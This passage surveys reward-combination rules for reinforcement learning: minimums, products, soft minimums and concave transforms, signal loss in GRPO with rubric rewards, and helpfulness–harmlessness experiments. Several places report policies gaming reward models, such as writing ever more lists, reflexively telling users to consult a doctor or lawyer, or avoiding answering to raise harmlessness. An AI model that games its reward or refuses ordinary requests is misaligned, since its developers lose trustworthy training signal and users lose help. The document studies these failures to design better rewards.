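The gradient also switches abruptly at ties. If correctness is 0.49 and brevity is 0.50, the gradient depends only on correctness, but once correctness rises by 0.02, it depends only on brevity. Van Krieken and colleagues show how this can trap an optimiser. They take the formula "(a or b) and (not-a or c)", score "or" by the maximum and "and" by the minimum, and start from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. Gradient ascent raises a until it passes 0.5. "Not-a or c" then has the lower score, so the optimiser reduces a again, and a stays around 0.5. From random starting points, gradient ascent found a fully true solution 88.8 percent of the time.

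The minimum does have one advantage over a product. Its non-zero gradient is always 1, so it doesn't shrink when a designer nests conjunctions. On a second formula, "a and b, or c and not-a", the minimum always reached the best solution, while the Łukasiewicz rules did so from about 83.5 percent of starting points.

### Masking and shadow-lifting

Masking occurs when improving any part of a combined score except the lowest leaves the score unchanged. It is a familiar problem in robot control, where engineers can write tasks in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A robustness metric scores how well a robot's movement satisfies the task, with 0 as the pass mark. When requirements are joined by "and", the traditional metric takes the minimum of their scores. If two requirements both stand at −1, a robot that improves one of them to −0.5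 still gets −1, so a learner that tries small variations can't tell that this one was better.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They call a rule shadow-lifting if, whenever all the scores are equal and nonzero, slightly raising any one of them raises the result. The minimum fails this test, while an average or a soft minimum passes it. They also prove that if a rule is smooth and symmetric, and returns x when every score is x, each of its n gradients must be 1/n when the scores are equal. So many entries in the table above are 0.1 because raising all ten scores together must raise the result by the same amount, and by symmetry each score contributes a tenth of it.

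Their main impossibility result concerns three properties:

- Soundness: the result is at least 0 exactly when every requirement holds.
- Idempotence: combining equal scores returns that score.
- Smoothness: the gradient exists and is continuous everywhere.

No rule for combining scores can be sound, idempotent and smooth. Suppose one requirement scores exactly 0, the pass mark, and the other scores above 0. A slight fall in the first score would make the conjunction fail, so by soundness and continuity the combined score must be 0, however small the second score is. Starting from the point where both scores are 0, raising either one alone therefore leaves the combined score at 0. If the rule is smooth, the rate at which the combined score changes when both scores rise together is the sum of the rates when each rises alone, so it is also zero. But idempotence requires the combined score to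 equal the two scores whenever they are the same, so it must rise as fast as they do.

In this setting, soundness rules out compensation, meaning that a surplus on one requirement cannot turn a failure on another into a pass. An average is smooth and idempotent but not sound, since it combines scores of −1 (a failure) and 3 into +1 (a pass). A soft minimum with T = 0.1 has the same fault on a smaller scale, combining −0.05 and 3 into +0.02. The minimum is sound and idempotent but not smooth.

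Varnai and Dimarogonas settle for weak smoothness, which allows the gradient to jump where two scores tie for lowest. If m is the lowest score and dᵢ = (xᵢ − m)/m, their operator is

A = Σ xᵢ exp(−νdᵢ) / Σ exp(−νdᵢ) when m > 0,

A = m Σ exp((1 + ν)dᵢ) / Σ exp(νdᵢ) when m < 0,

and 0 when m = 0. The number ν controls the sharpness, and the operator approaches the minimum as ν grows. It is sound, idempotent, symmetric, weakly smooth and shadow-lifting, it stays between the lowest and highest scores, and multiplying every score by a positive constant multiplies the result by the same constant.

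They show that any rule with all these properties must sometimes give a lower result when a score rises. With ν = 3 and one score fixed at −1, raising the other from −1 to −0.6 lifts the result from −1 to −0.92, but raising it further to 1 lowers the result to about −1. A robot that already satisfies one requirement could therefore get a higher result by satisfying it less well. Shadow-lifting also rules out associativity, so the result depends on whether the designer combines three scores at once or two first and then the third.

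In the test task, a simulated robot starts midway between two small regions and has to keep visiting both, with no more than four seconds between visits to each. A learning algorithm tried variations on its current controller and moved towards the better ones, with no, weak or strong guidance about when to reach each region. The second rule in the table comes from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), which replaces the minimum with arithmetic and geometric means. Each figure is the percentage of 25 runs that found a workable solution.

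| Rule | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48 | 28 | 92 |
| Operator of Varnai and Dimarogonas | 60 | 100 | 100 |

In successful runs, the new operator satisfied the task 20 to 25 percent sooner than the minimum. But without guidance, the minimum succeeded more often than the new operator, and the arithmetic-geometric mean did worst even though it is shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that it gives too much reward for improving individual requirements, and that its sudden jumps in value did not suit the learning algorithm. More signal for partial progress evidently doesn't guarantee better learning, since some partial progress can lead to a dead end. The evidence comes from a single small task, so it doesn't show which rule is better in general.

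### How often a group teaches nothing

Most rubric judges return 0 or 1, and a conjunction of such verdicts has only two values. If a response earns 1 with probability q, all G responses in a GRPO group get the same reward with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that when the policy succeeds on a prompt 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of that prompt's groups of eight are wasted.

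Suppose a rubric has ten criteria and a response meets each one with probability 0.7, independently of the others. It meets all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent. The probability that a group of eight responses contains no success is then (1 − 0.028)⁸, or about 80 percent, and a group with no success provides no information about how to improve. The table repeats the calculation with the criteria split into smaller conjunctions of equal weight, whose results the trainer adds. Its last column shows the share of the full reward that a response can earn while failing the hardest criterion.

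| Arrangement | Chance that one conjunction holds | Groups with equal rewards | Reward available without the hardest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conjunction of ten | 2.8% | 80% | 0 |
| Two conjunctions of five | 17% | 5% | 50% |
| Five conjunctions of two | 49% | 0.02% | 80% |
| Ten separate criteria | 70% | 0.004% | 90% |

Splitting the rubric once removes most of the waste, but allows a response to earn half the reward without meeting the hardest criterion.

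The share of groups wasted also depends strongly on how good the policy already is. With a single conjunction of ten criteria, it is 99 percent if each criterion holds with probability 0.5, 40 percent at 0.8, and 3 percent at 0.9. At 0.95 it is about 2 percent, mostly from groups in which every response meets all ten criteria, and a sum of the ten verdicts would waste almost exactly the same share. A conjunction therefore loses much more signal than a sum early in training, but not later.

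Real criteria are not independent, and prompts differ in difficulty. Full success is more common when criteria tend to be met together. But for a given average success rate, differences in difficulty concentrate successes on a few easy prompts and leave most groups on the hard ones with none. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, about two-thirds of groups had identical rewards when one conjunction covered the whole checklist.

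*RuACT* (2026) used GRPO and a summed reward to train a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. It made 122,768 observations of how a group of responses scored on a criterion. No response met the criterion in 25 percent of them, and every response met it in another 36 percent. In both cases the criterion had no effect on the advantages. About 75 percent of the groups had at least one criterion that no response met and at least one that every response met. If the reward had been a single conjunction over the whole rubric, one criterion that no response met would have made every reward in the group zero, so at least about three-quarters of the groups would have provided no learning signal.

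The learning signal also disappears when every response in a group succeeds. In the retrieval experiments of Bansal and colleagues, rewards differed within only 6.5 percent of groups when the reward was 1 for finding the right document and 0 otherwise. All eight responses failed in 18 percent of groups. If both figures describe the same training data, all eight must have succeeded in about 75 percent. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found equal rewards in 24.5 percent of 32,653 groups, and reports that in almost all of these the responses met every criterion. Replacing a conjunction with a sum of the same verdicts doesn't help in these cases, so the designer needs harder prompts or additional criteria.

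### All-or-nothing rewards in practice

Direct comparisons do not show that an all-or-nothing reward always trains worse. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions and compared three rewards: 1 for meeting every criterion and 0 otherwise, the fraction of criteria met, and the average of the two. The benchmark counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion.

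| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier turns of a conversation | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The paper prints 55.7 as the last average, but its three category scores average 52.8.) The all-or-nothing reward did best overall, perhaps partly because it matches how the benchmark is scored. The fractional reward did better by 8 points on instructions carried over from earlier turns, but lowered performance on complex instructions by 11 points. The paper suggests that fractional rewards may also pass on more of the judge's errors on individual criteria. The ranking is uncertain because the paper reports only one result per reward and the results vary so much across categories.

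*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) made a similar comparison with three smaller models. The all-or-nothing reward beat the fraction in 15 of 21 results across four instruction-following benchmarks. The largest difference was with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, which scored 66.8 percent on one benchmark with the all-or-nothing reward and 56.9 percent with the fraction. Training that model on the fraction became unstable, and its accuracy dropped sharply. *Rubrics to Tokens* attributes this to reward ambiguity, meaning that responses with different failures can earn the same fraction.

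Sparsity did little harm, probably because these models could often meet every constraint before training. They did so on 22 to 83 percent of test prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. If all prompts were equally hard, a success rate of 22 percent would leave only about 14 percent of groups of eight with no success. A medical checklist of 20 to 30 criteria is much harder to complete. Similarly, the minimum of correctness and brevity worked reasonably well only for models that could already achieve both.

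### What each remedy lets back in

Suppose responses meet one hard criterion only 2 percent of the time. In 85 percent of groups of eight, no response meets it. Any rule that gives no credit when that criterion fails, such as a conjunction or a gate with that criterion as its primary score, then gives every response in the group a reward of zero. Any learning signal in those groups has to come from giving credit for other criteria while the hard one fails, which also makes compensation possible. The remedies differ in how much of this credit they give and when.

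Only sampling more responses leaves the reward unchanged. If a response has an independent 70 percent chance of meeting each of ten criteria, increasing the group size from 8 to 64 cuts the share of groups in which no response meets all ten from 80 to 16 percent, but it takes eight times as many responses.

A soft minimum over 0/1 verdicts gives a higher reward for each additional criterion met, so equal rewards are as rare as under a sum. With T = 0.1, meeting nine of ten criteria earns 0.23 and meeting eight earns 0.16. With T = 0.5, meeting nine earns 0.75, compared with 0.68 under the root-mean-square rule and 0.9 under the average.

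These levels understate the compensation under GRPO. If four responses meet nine criteria and four meet eight, the soft minimum with T = 0.1 gives advantages of +1 and −1, exactly as an average would. If instead one response meets all ten, four meet nine and three meet eight, the full success gets +2.63, while those meeting nine get −0.26 and those meeting eight get −0.52. The rule behaves like an average until some response succeeds completely, and much more like a conjunction afterwards. Li and colleagues also analyse Dr.GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It would keep the partial credit small in both cases, but learning from groups without a full success would be slower.

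Taking the logarithm of a product doesn't change how it ranks single responses or the rate at which one score can be traded for another, so high scores offset low ones within a response no more than before. It replaces the product's vanishing gradient for each score xᵢ with 1/xᵢ, which depends only on that score. Van Krieken and colleagues found this promising for learning, and *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls the log-product the most effective rule of its kind for statements of the form "all of these hold". Maximising it is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss that classifiers commonly use, with every correct label set to 1.

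The logarithm's gradient becomes very large near zero, reaching 100 at a score of 0.01 and 1,000 at 0.001. If noise in a judge doubles a score from 0.01 to 0.02, the reward rises as much as it would for a real improvement from 0.5 to 1. A verdict of exactly 0 gives a reward of minus infinity, so logarithms can't be applied directly to 0/1 verdicts.

A logarithm can also change which responses GRPO reinforces. Suppose the products for eight responses are 0.9 four times, 0.5 three times and 0.0001 once. With raw rewards, the advantages are +0.86, −0.45 and −2.10, so the 0.5 responses become less likely. With logarithms, the advantages are +0.46, +0.26 and −2.63, so the 0.5 responses become more likely, because the one near-zero product pulls the mean below the logarithm of 0.5.

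Adding a small constant before taking the logarithm limits the gradient but again allows high scores to compensate for a low one. With log(x + 0.1), the gradient never exceeds 10, and a fall in one score from 1 to 0 lowers the total by 2.40. Raising four other scores from 0.5 to 1 adds 2.42, enough to offset that loss.

The designer can also give **partial credit** for each criterion a response meets. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that this helps most early in training, when nearly all responses are imperfect and a binary reward can't separate poor ones from nearly complete ones. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) adopts the design principle that a GRPO reward should not reduce partial credit to a binary result.

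*ARBOR* (2026) measured the effect on agents that answer questions by searching. Adding rubric scores for the search process produced differences in reward in 32 to 42 percent of the groups that had none when only the answer counted, and in 54 to 61 percent of the groups in which every answer was wrong. However, an agent can then earn credit for a good search even if its answer is wrong. Similarly, if half the reward comes from a conjunction of ten criteria and half from the fraction met, as in the mixed reward of *AdvancedIF*, a response that fails only the hardest criterion earns 45 percent of the maximum.

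Bansal and colleagues limit partial credit by multiplying a graded retrieval score by two factors, one with a floor of 0.4 for preserving the user's question and one with a floor of 0.5 for clean formatting. Both factors have a maximum of 1. A search query that fails completely on both still keeps 20 percent of its retrieval score, so the reward can distinguish it from a query that retrieves nothing. They average this product with a rubric score. The full reward varied within 44 percent of groups, compared with 6.5 percent for the binary reward, and improved two retrieval measures by up to 6 and 6.7 percent. These gains reflect the whole change of reward, not just the floors.

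*Rubrics to Tokens* gives credit to parts of a response. A second model predicts which tokens determine whether the response meets each constraint. Training adds a token-level signal to the usual all-or-nothing advantage, favouring the relevant tokens when the constraint holds and discouraging them when it fails. A group with no fully successful response therefore still produces a signal. The method outperformed the plain all-or-nothing reward in all 21 results and added 8.5 percent to the computing time. It averages the token signals over constraints, so training still reinforces meeting an easy constraint when a hard one fails. The signals within a response average zero, so they affect which of its tokens become more likely but not how it ranks against other responses.

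A designer can use a curriculum that starts with a lenient rule and tightens it as the policy improves. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest varying ν during training but didn't test this. For a rubric, training could begin with five conjunctions of two criteria each, regroup them into two conjunctions of five, and finish with one conjunction of all ten. Compensation would be possible only before the final stage. In the independent example, that stage would waste only 3 percent of groups if each criterion held 90 percent of the time by then.

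The forgiving stage may teach the policy to neglect the hard criterion. Suppose that when the stage ends, the policy meets each of nine easy criteria 95 percent of the time and the hard one still only 2 percent. The average score is 86 percent, which looks like good progress, but the policy meets all ten criteria only 1.3 percent of the time. Switching to the full conjunction at that point would waste 90 percent of groups. The designer should therefore decide when to tighten the rule based on how often the policy already meets the stricter conjunction, not on the average score.

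## Soft minimums built from concave transforms

Adding the logarithms of the scores, instead of multiplying the scores, is one case of a more general construction. The designer passes each score through a function f that always rises but flattens as the score goes up, then adds the results:

R = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ).

A function of this shape is concave. The reward is still a sum, but a point gained on a low score adds more to it than a point gained on a high one.

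### How flattening favours the lowest score

The exchange rate between two scores is the ratio of the slopes, f′(xᵢ)/f′(xⱼ), which is how much xⱼ must rise to offset each unit of a small drop in xᵢ. If f flattens as scores rise, the rate is above 1 whenever xᵢ is the lower score. Every score keeps some gradient as long as the slope never reaches zero. Unlike in a product, that gradient doesn't depend on the other scores.

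Summing −exp(−x/T) over n scores gives −n exp(−S/T), where S is their soft minimum. This sum rises whenever S rises, so it ranks single responses in the same order as S. The two can rank policies differently when outcomes are uncertain. With T = 1, a policy that always reaches S = 0 has a sum of −n. A policy that reaches S = 1 half the time and S = −1 the other half has the same average S, but its average sum is about −1.54n. Summing the transformed scores therefore penalises risk as well as imbalance between scores.

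If f has a ceiling, a very high score can make up for only a limited loss elsewhere. The logarithm has no ceiling, so a large enough gain can offset any finite loss.

### Functions based on loss aversion

In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) built several such functions for agents with multiple objectives. They started from loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about avoiding a loss than making an equal gain. They argue that this makes biological sense because missing out on water matters more the thirstier an animal is. They also suggest that keeping any one objective from dominating may help against Goodhart's law, but they did not test this directly.

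Three of their functions treat every objective alike:

- Exponential loss aversion (ELA): f(x) = 1 − exp(−x).
- Split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA): f(x) = ln(x + 1) when x is above 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.
- Linear-exponential loss aversion (LELA): f(x) = x + 1 − exp(−x).

ELA differs only by a constant from an earlier function, −exp(−x), known as MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials), so it ranks outcomes the same way as a soft minimum with T = 1. SFELLA treats losses as ELA does but uses a logarithm for gains, so their contribution has no upper limit. The table shows how far one score must rise from 0 to offset another score's fall from 0.

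| Function | Fall to −1 | Fall to −2 | Fall to −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LELA | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21 |
| SFELLA | 4.6 | 594 | 194 million |
| ELA | impossible | impossible | impossible |

ELA can't exceed 1, so no rise in one score can offset a fall below −0.69 in another. SFELLA allows compensation in principle, but offsetting a fall to −3 takes such a large rise in another score that this makes little practical difference.

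### The thresholded alternative

Smith and colleagues compared their functions with thresholded lexicographic ordering, a rule from *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021). Vamplew and colleagues gave an agent a primary reward for its task and an alignment reward that falls when the agent disturbs its surroundings. Under their rule, the agent compares actions by alignment value first, treating all values above a threshold as equal. It compares primary values only when the alignment values tie.

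Suppose the threshold is −0.5. Actions with alignment values of −0.1 and −0.4 then count as equally aligned, so the one with the higher primary reward ranks first. An action at −0.6 ranks below both, however much primary reward it would bring.

The sharp boundary causes problems during learning. Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy value estimates interfere with non-linear rules for choosing actions. A small error can move an estimate across the threshold and reverse the agent's choice. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies another class of tasks on which learning with thresholds fails. In its example, the main objective is to reach a goal and the other objectives depend on the route taken. It proposes adjusting the policy to improve the most important unmet objective while preserving those ranked above it.

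### Results in four small worlds

Smith and colleagues used four tiny grid worlds from the earlier work. For each possible action, the agent estimates the future primary reward and the future alignment reward, applies f to each estimate, and adds the results. A performance measure hidden from the agent represents the true objective.

In Breakable Bottles, the agent carries bottles along a five-tile corridor. Carrying two at once is faster, but the agent may drop one, and each broken bottle lowers the hidden measure by 50 points. In Unbreakable Bottles, the agent can pick up what it drops. In Sokoban, a box blocks the way, and the agent can push it into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take longer and push it to one side. In Doors, the agent can go through two doors, either leaving them open or closing them behind it, or it can take a longer route.

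Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every condition 100 times. The table gives average scores on the hidden measure during and after training.

| Task | Sum | ELA | SFELLA | Threshold | Sum, after | SFELLA, after | Threshold, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 28.8 | 16.4 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.6 |
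| Doors | −0.5 | −9.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Sokoban | −15.0 | 5.3 | −10.3 | 10.8 | −4.0 | 4.4 | 40.0 |

In Doors, the transform changes the agent's choice. Leaving the doors open earns 45 in primary reward and −1 in alignment, a sum of 44, while closing them earns 43 and 0, a sum of 43. An agent maximising the sum would therefore leave them open, although the hidden measure deducts 10 points for each open door. Under SFELLA, leaving them open scores ln 46 − 1.72, or 2.11, and closing them scores ln 44, or 3.78, so the agent would close them.

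ELA's ceiling may explain its poor results during training in Doors. ELA maps primary rewards of 43 and 45 to values that differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register next to 1. The agent then has almost no reason to prefer a faster route.

In Breakable Bottles, SFELLA and the threshold rule ended at the same score, but SFELLA made fewer mistakes before reaching it. In some runs of the threshold rule, primary reward stalled around episode 2,000 and recovered only around episode 4,000. An agent holding two bottles could not put one down, and every way of finishing carried too much risk of breakage, so it did nothing useful. SFELLA always gives the primary reward some weight, which makes this paralysis less likely. Smith and colleagues expect paralysis to become more common as the number of objectives grows. They suggest that the agent ask a person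 for help when a non-linear rule blocks the action that summing the objectives would favor and leaves no other usable plan.

To test whether SFELLA's smoothness explained its faster learning, Smith and colleagues rounded the agent's estimates before transforming them. In Breakable Bottles, rounding alignment to the nearest whole number lowered the training average from about 6.5 to 4.1. In Unbreakable Bottles, the same rounding slightly raised the average, so smoothness doesn't always help.

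SFELLA clearly fails in Sokoban. Its final average of 4.36 is exactly what 100 runs would average if 19 earned the best score of 40 and 81 earned −4, the score for trapping the box in the corner. The threshold rule reached 40. Smith and colleagues suggest that getting alignment right before pursuing the primary reward may be especially important in this task.

### When one objective changes scale

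Smith and colleagues then multiplied one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. SFELLA handles a larger primary reward well because a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. If the primary reward in Doors is k times as large, leaving the doors open gains ln(45k + 1) − ln(43k + 1), which never exceeds 0.05, but still incurs a penalty of 1.72. SFELLA closed the doors at every primary scale, while summing the rewards left them open at the original scale and above.

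Losses are not protected in this way. When the alignment reward is scaled down to a hundredth, the open doors lower SFELLA's score by only 0.01, less than the 0.04 it gains, so it leaves them open. The threshold rule failed even at a tenth, presumably because the smaller harm no longer fell below its fixed threshold. When the alignment reward is scaled up a hundredfold, SFELLA turns a loss of 1 into about −10⁴³. Its average score during training then fell to −3.5 in Breakable Bottles and 18.7 in Unbreakable Bottles, whereas the sum scored 6.1 and 27.4.

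Across the four tasks, SFELLA did significantly better than the threshold rule during training in 10 of 16 tests with a rescaled primary reward, and worse in five. With a rescaled alignment reward, it did better in six of 16 tests and worse in two according to the published table, though the text reports only five as better. The paper's abstract describes SFELLA as somewhat robust to changes of scale, but its discussion says the findings were contrary to the hypothesis that SFELLA's advantage would be greatest under such changes.

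Weighted sums also did well in the same tests. With alignment multiplied by 100, the plain sum finished within 0.1 points of the best score on all four tasks, including Sokoban. During training it also averaged more than the original threshold rule on every task, by a wide margin in Breakable Bottles (6.1 against 1.8) and slightly in the other three. The experiments show that SFELLA can avoid some bad trade-offs when nobody has found the right weight, although in Sokoban it needed rescaling too. They don't show that a concave transform beats a well-weighted sum.

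All four tasks are small enough for the agent to store separate estimates for every position and action. Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA for standardised scores, mostly between −3 and 3, but these tasks have returns above 40. They propose multiplying each score by its own constant first but did not try it, and doing so would bring back a form of weighting.

### A ceiling and a large opportunity

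Another experiment compared SFELLA with MORE, whose function has an upper limit. The agent had to balance food and drink, and collecting either one used up the other. It could also visit a tile for gold, which never ran out, but collecting gold used up both food and drink.

The two agents collected about the same amount of gold when each visit to the gold tile yielded 0.1 units. At 1.6 units per visit, SFELLA spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the tile and MORE spent 40, so SFELLA collected about 413 units and MORE about 64. SFELLA ended with slightly less food and drink than MORE. MORE visited the tile most often when a visit yielded 0.2 to 0.4 units, and less often at higher yields because it already held enough gold that it had little to gain from more.

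SFELLA accepts a small loss in exchange for a large gain, which Smith and colleagues count as an advantage. If gold were a score that the policy could inflate, the same behaviour would be a weakness. A ceiling limits how much loss a false gain can offset, but it also limits the response to a real gain.

### A score as the chance of being good

The functions above come from a general view of losses. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive theirs from probability. They start with reward models trained on human preferences between pairs of responses. In the usual model of such data, known as Bradley–Terry, people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

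σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here r is the reward model's score. Wang and colleagues call a response good in some respect if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Their centred reward, z, is the response's score minus the reference's score. The chance that the response is good is σ(z).

The next step uses a known result about training with a KL penalty. If the reward is u, the penalty has strength γ, and π₀ is the policy before training, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

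π₀(y) exp(u(y)/γ).

Wang and colleagues want a policy that favours responses in proportion to

π₀(y) P(good | y)^(1/γ).

With γ = 1, this is what the original policy would produce if a filter kept each response with probability P(good | y). The two expressions match if u = log P(good | y), so the right reward for one sub-objective is log σ(z).

For several sub-objectives, the aim becomes a response that is good in every respect. If the judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the chance of this is σ(z₁) × … × σ(zₙ). Taking the logarithm gives

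u = log σ(z₁) + … + log σ(zₙ).

The sum of the transformed scores then equals the log-probability that the response is good in every respect. This sum is the logarithm of a product of probabilities rather than of arbitrary scores.

### How much a high score can buy

The function log σ(z) is close to z when z is very negative and approaches 0 as z grows. At z = 0 it is −0.69, so raising a centred score from 0 without limit gains at most 0.69. Lowering a score from 0 to −3 reduces its contribution by 2.36, to −3.05. Raising three other scores from 0 without limit would not make up that loss.

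Wang and colleagues compare a response that people would judge good with probability 0.9 on each of two properties with one whose probabilities are 0.45 and 0.99. Each response's centred rewards add up to about 4.39, so a raw sum gives them the same score. The first response has a 0.81 chance of being good on both properties and the second has a 0.45 chance, so training on the transformed sum with γ = 1 favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

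The ceiling also matters with a single reward. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. With γ = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten, whereas training on the transformed score raises it by about 1 percent. A reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably, so training on the raw score strongly favors the second because of a difference that may not be real.

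The protection is weaker when a response fails in several ways. Well below the reference, log σ(z) is almost a straight line, so a gain in one bad score offsets a nearly equal loss in another. Centred scores of −3 and −9 give a total of −12.05, and two scores of −6 give −12.00. ELA would give −8,121 and −805, so it strongly favours the balanced pair. An exploit that lifts a score from −3 to 0 also still gains 2.36, compared with 3 under the raw score. The transform mainly limits exploits that push a score far above an adequate level.

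### Choosing the reference

Preference data do not fix a reward model's zero point, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes none of the model's predicted preferences. It does, however, move those scores along the transform's curve. Wang and colleagues found that applying the log-sigmoid without centring the scores made training worse, and that centring alone made no difference.

The reference score also determines how closely the rule resembles a conjunction. Suppose response A has raw scores of 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and response B has 2 and 1.5. The table uses the same reference score for both properties.

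| Reference score | Reward for A | Reward for B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6.32 | −6.58 | A |
| 0 | −0.71 | −0.33 | B |
| −5 | −0.007 | −0.002 | B |

With a reference of 5, both responses score far below it, and the rule prefers A, as a plain sum does. With a reference of −5, both count as almost certainly good, so there is little left to learn.

Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good, achievable by the model, and in a range where the reward model makes meaningful predictions. For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the untrained policy's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness alone, they used variations on "I can't answer that". When combining the two, they used lower references so that training would not level off too early. Lowering one reference makes that score level off sooner and shifts training toward the other. The references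 therefore act as weights, which the designer still has to choose.

### What independence assumes

The reward models estimate the chance that a response is good on each property separately, and these estimates don't determine the chance that it is good on all of them. Suppose 80 percent of people would call a response helpful and 70 percent would call it harmless. If the judgements are independent, 56 percent would call it both. If everyone who calls it harmless also calls it helpful, 70 percent would call it both, which is the minimum of the two figures. If the two judgements overlap as little as possible, 50 percent would, which is the Łukasiewicz conjunction, 0.8 + 0.7 − 1.

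The product, the minimum and the Łukasiewicz rule can therefore each be right, depending on how the judgements relate. Independence concerns only how people disagree about a given response, so helpful responses can still be harmless more or less often than unhelpful ones. It would fail if some people are strict about everything, because they would tend to judge the same response both unhelpful and harmful.

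The log-sigmoid sum, which is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, fails most obviously when two scores measure the same thing. If two models both estimate that a response is harmless with probability 0.7, the product is 0.49, even though the response is no more dangerous. The sum suits different goals better than repeated measurements of one goal, because it counts near-duplicate criteria twice.

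### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on a public dataset of human preferences between assistant replies. They trained one reward model of 220 million parameters for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then used both to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and a separate PaLM 2 judge.

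When policies were trained on one reward at a time, the transformed reward did better than the raw reward under both evaluators, at every distance from the original policy. It also reduced two shortcuts. Policies trained on raw helpfulness wrote more and more lists, as Eisenstein and colleagues had observed, and policies trained on raw harmlessness often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. With only one reward, the improvement came from the flattening and not from conjunction.

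For the combined reward, a response counted as a success if the larger reward model scored it above the original policy's median on both properties. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. The transformed sum did better than this baseline both in reinforcement learning and in selecting the best of up to 191 responses. Policies trained on it also had more balanced scores, while the raw sum tended to produce one high score and one low one.

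The advantage appeared even when the policy had moved little from its starting point. Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the advantage to the conjunction, because a policy that close to the original has little room to exploit the reward models. The gap grew much larger as training moved the policy further. They found that the weighted sum made hacking worse than a single reward did. The policy pursued very high harmlessness scores, then exploited the helpfulness model harder to keep the helpfulness score up.

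The success measure favours the method somewhat because it requires both properties, as the transformed reward does. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. The separate judge is a useful check on this, but it is also a model and may make errors of its own.

### Scores of 0 and 1

The construction stops working as a conjunction when every score is 0 or 1. If a response meets k of n criteria, adding the same transform over all of them gives

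n f(0) + k ( f(1) − f(0) ),

which is a straight-line function of k, whatever the shape of f. Li and colleagues show this for the log-sigmoid, which they used as a baseline for two 0/1 scores. The GRPO advantages equal those of plain addition, so the transform cannot stop a policy from giving up correctness for brevity.

The soft minimum avoids this because it takes a logarithm after adding, which changes the spacing of the rewards and so the advantages. A designer whose checklist gives yes-or-no verdicts therefore needs to either use that outer logarithm or replace the verdicts with graded scores, such as the judge's probability that each criterion holds.

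### Later uses and comparisons

Later work supports parts of both proposals. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, base their transform on the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe utility that rises steeply when a person has almost nothing and levels off as they gain more. In the version they chose, a score r with threshold τ becomes

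ln(r − τ + 1) above the threshold, and β(r − τ) below it.

This function uses SFELLA's logarithm above the threshold and a straight line with slope β below it, so losses count heavily but don't grow exponentially. With β = 2, a fall of 1, 2 or 3 below the threshold is offset by a rise of 6.4, 54 or 402 in another transformed score.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small open model, on helpfulness and harmlessness, and transformed only the harmlessness score. Excluding ties, the model trained on the transformed reward beat one trained on an equal-weight sum in 75 percent of harmlessness comparisons and 52 percent of helpfulness comparisons. Their figures imply that 56 percent of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the transformed-reward model won about 33 percent of all harmlessness comparisons and lost 11 percent.

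In this experiment, removing the extra slope below the threshold, which penalizes low scores more heavily, severely reduced helpfulness because the policy often avoided answering. Removing the flattening above the threshold, which limits high scores, changed little. Some of the benefit may also come from giving harmlessness more weight, since the comparison used equal weights.

Favouring the lower score doesn't always help. Yuan and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to lower-scoring sub-objectives instead of applying a fixed transform. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, it averaged 78.7, compared with 78.9 for fixed equal weights and 57.9 before training. All three scores rose substantially under equal weights, so there was little neglect to correct.

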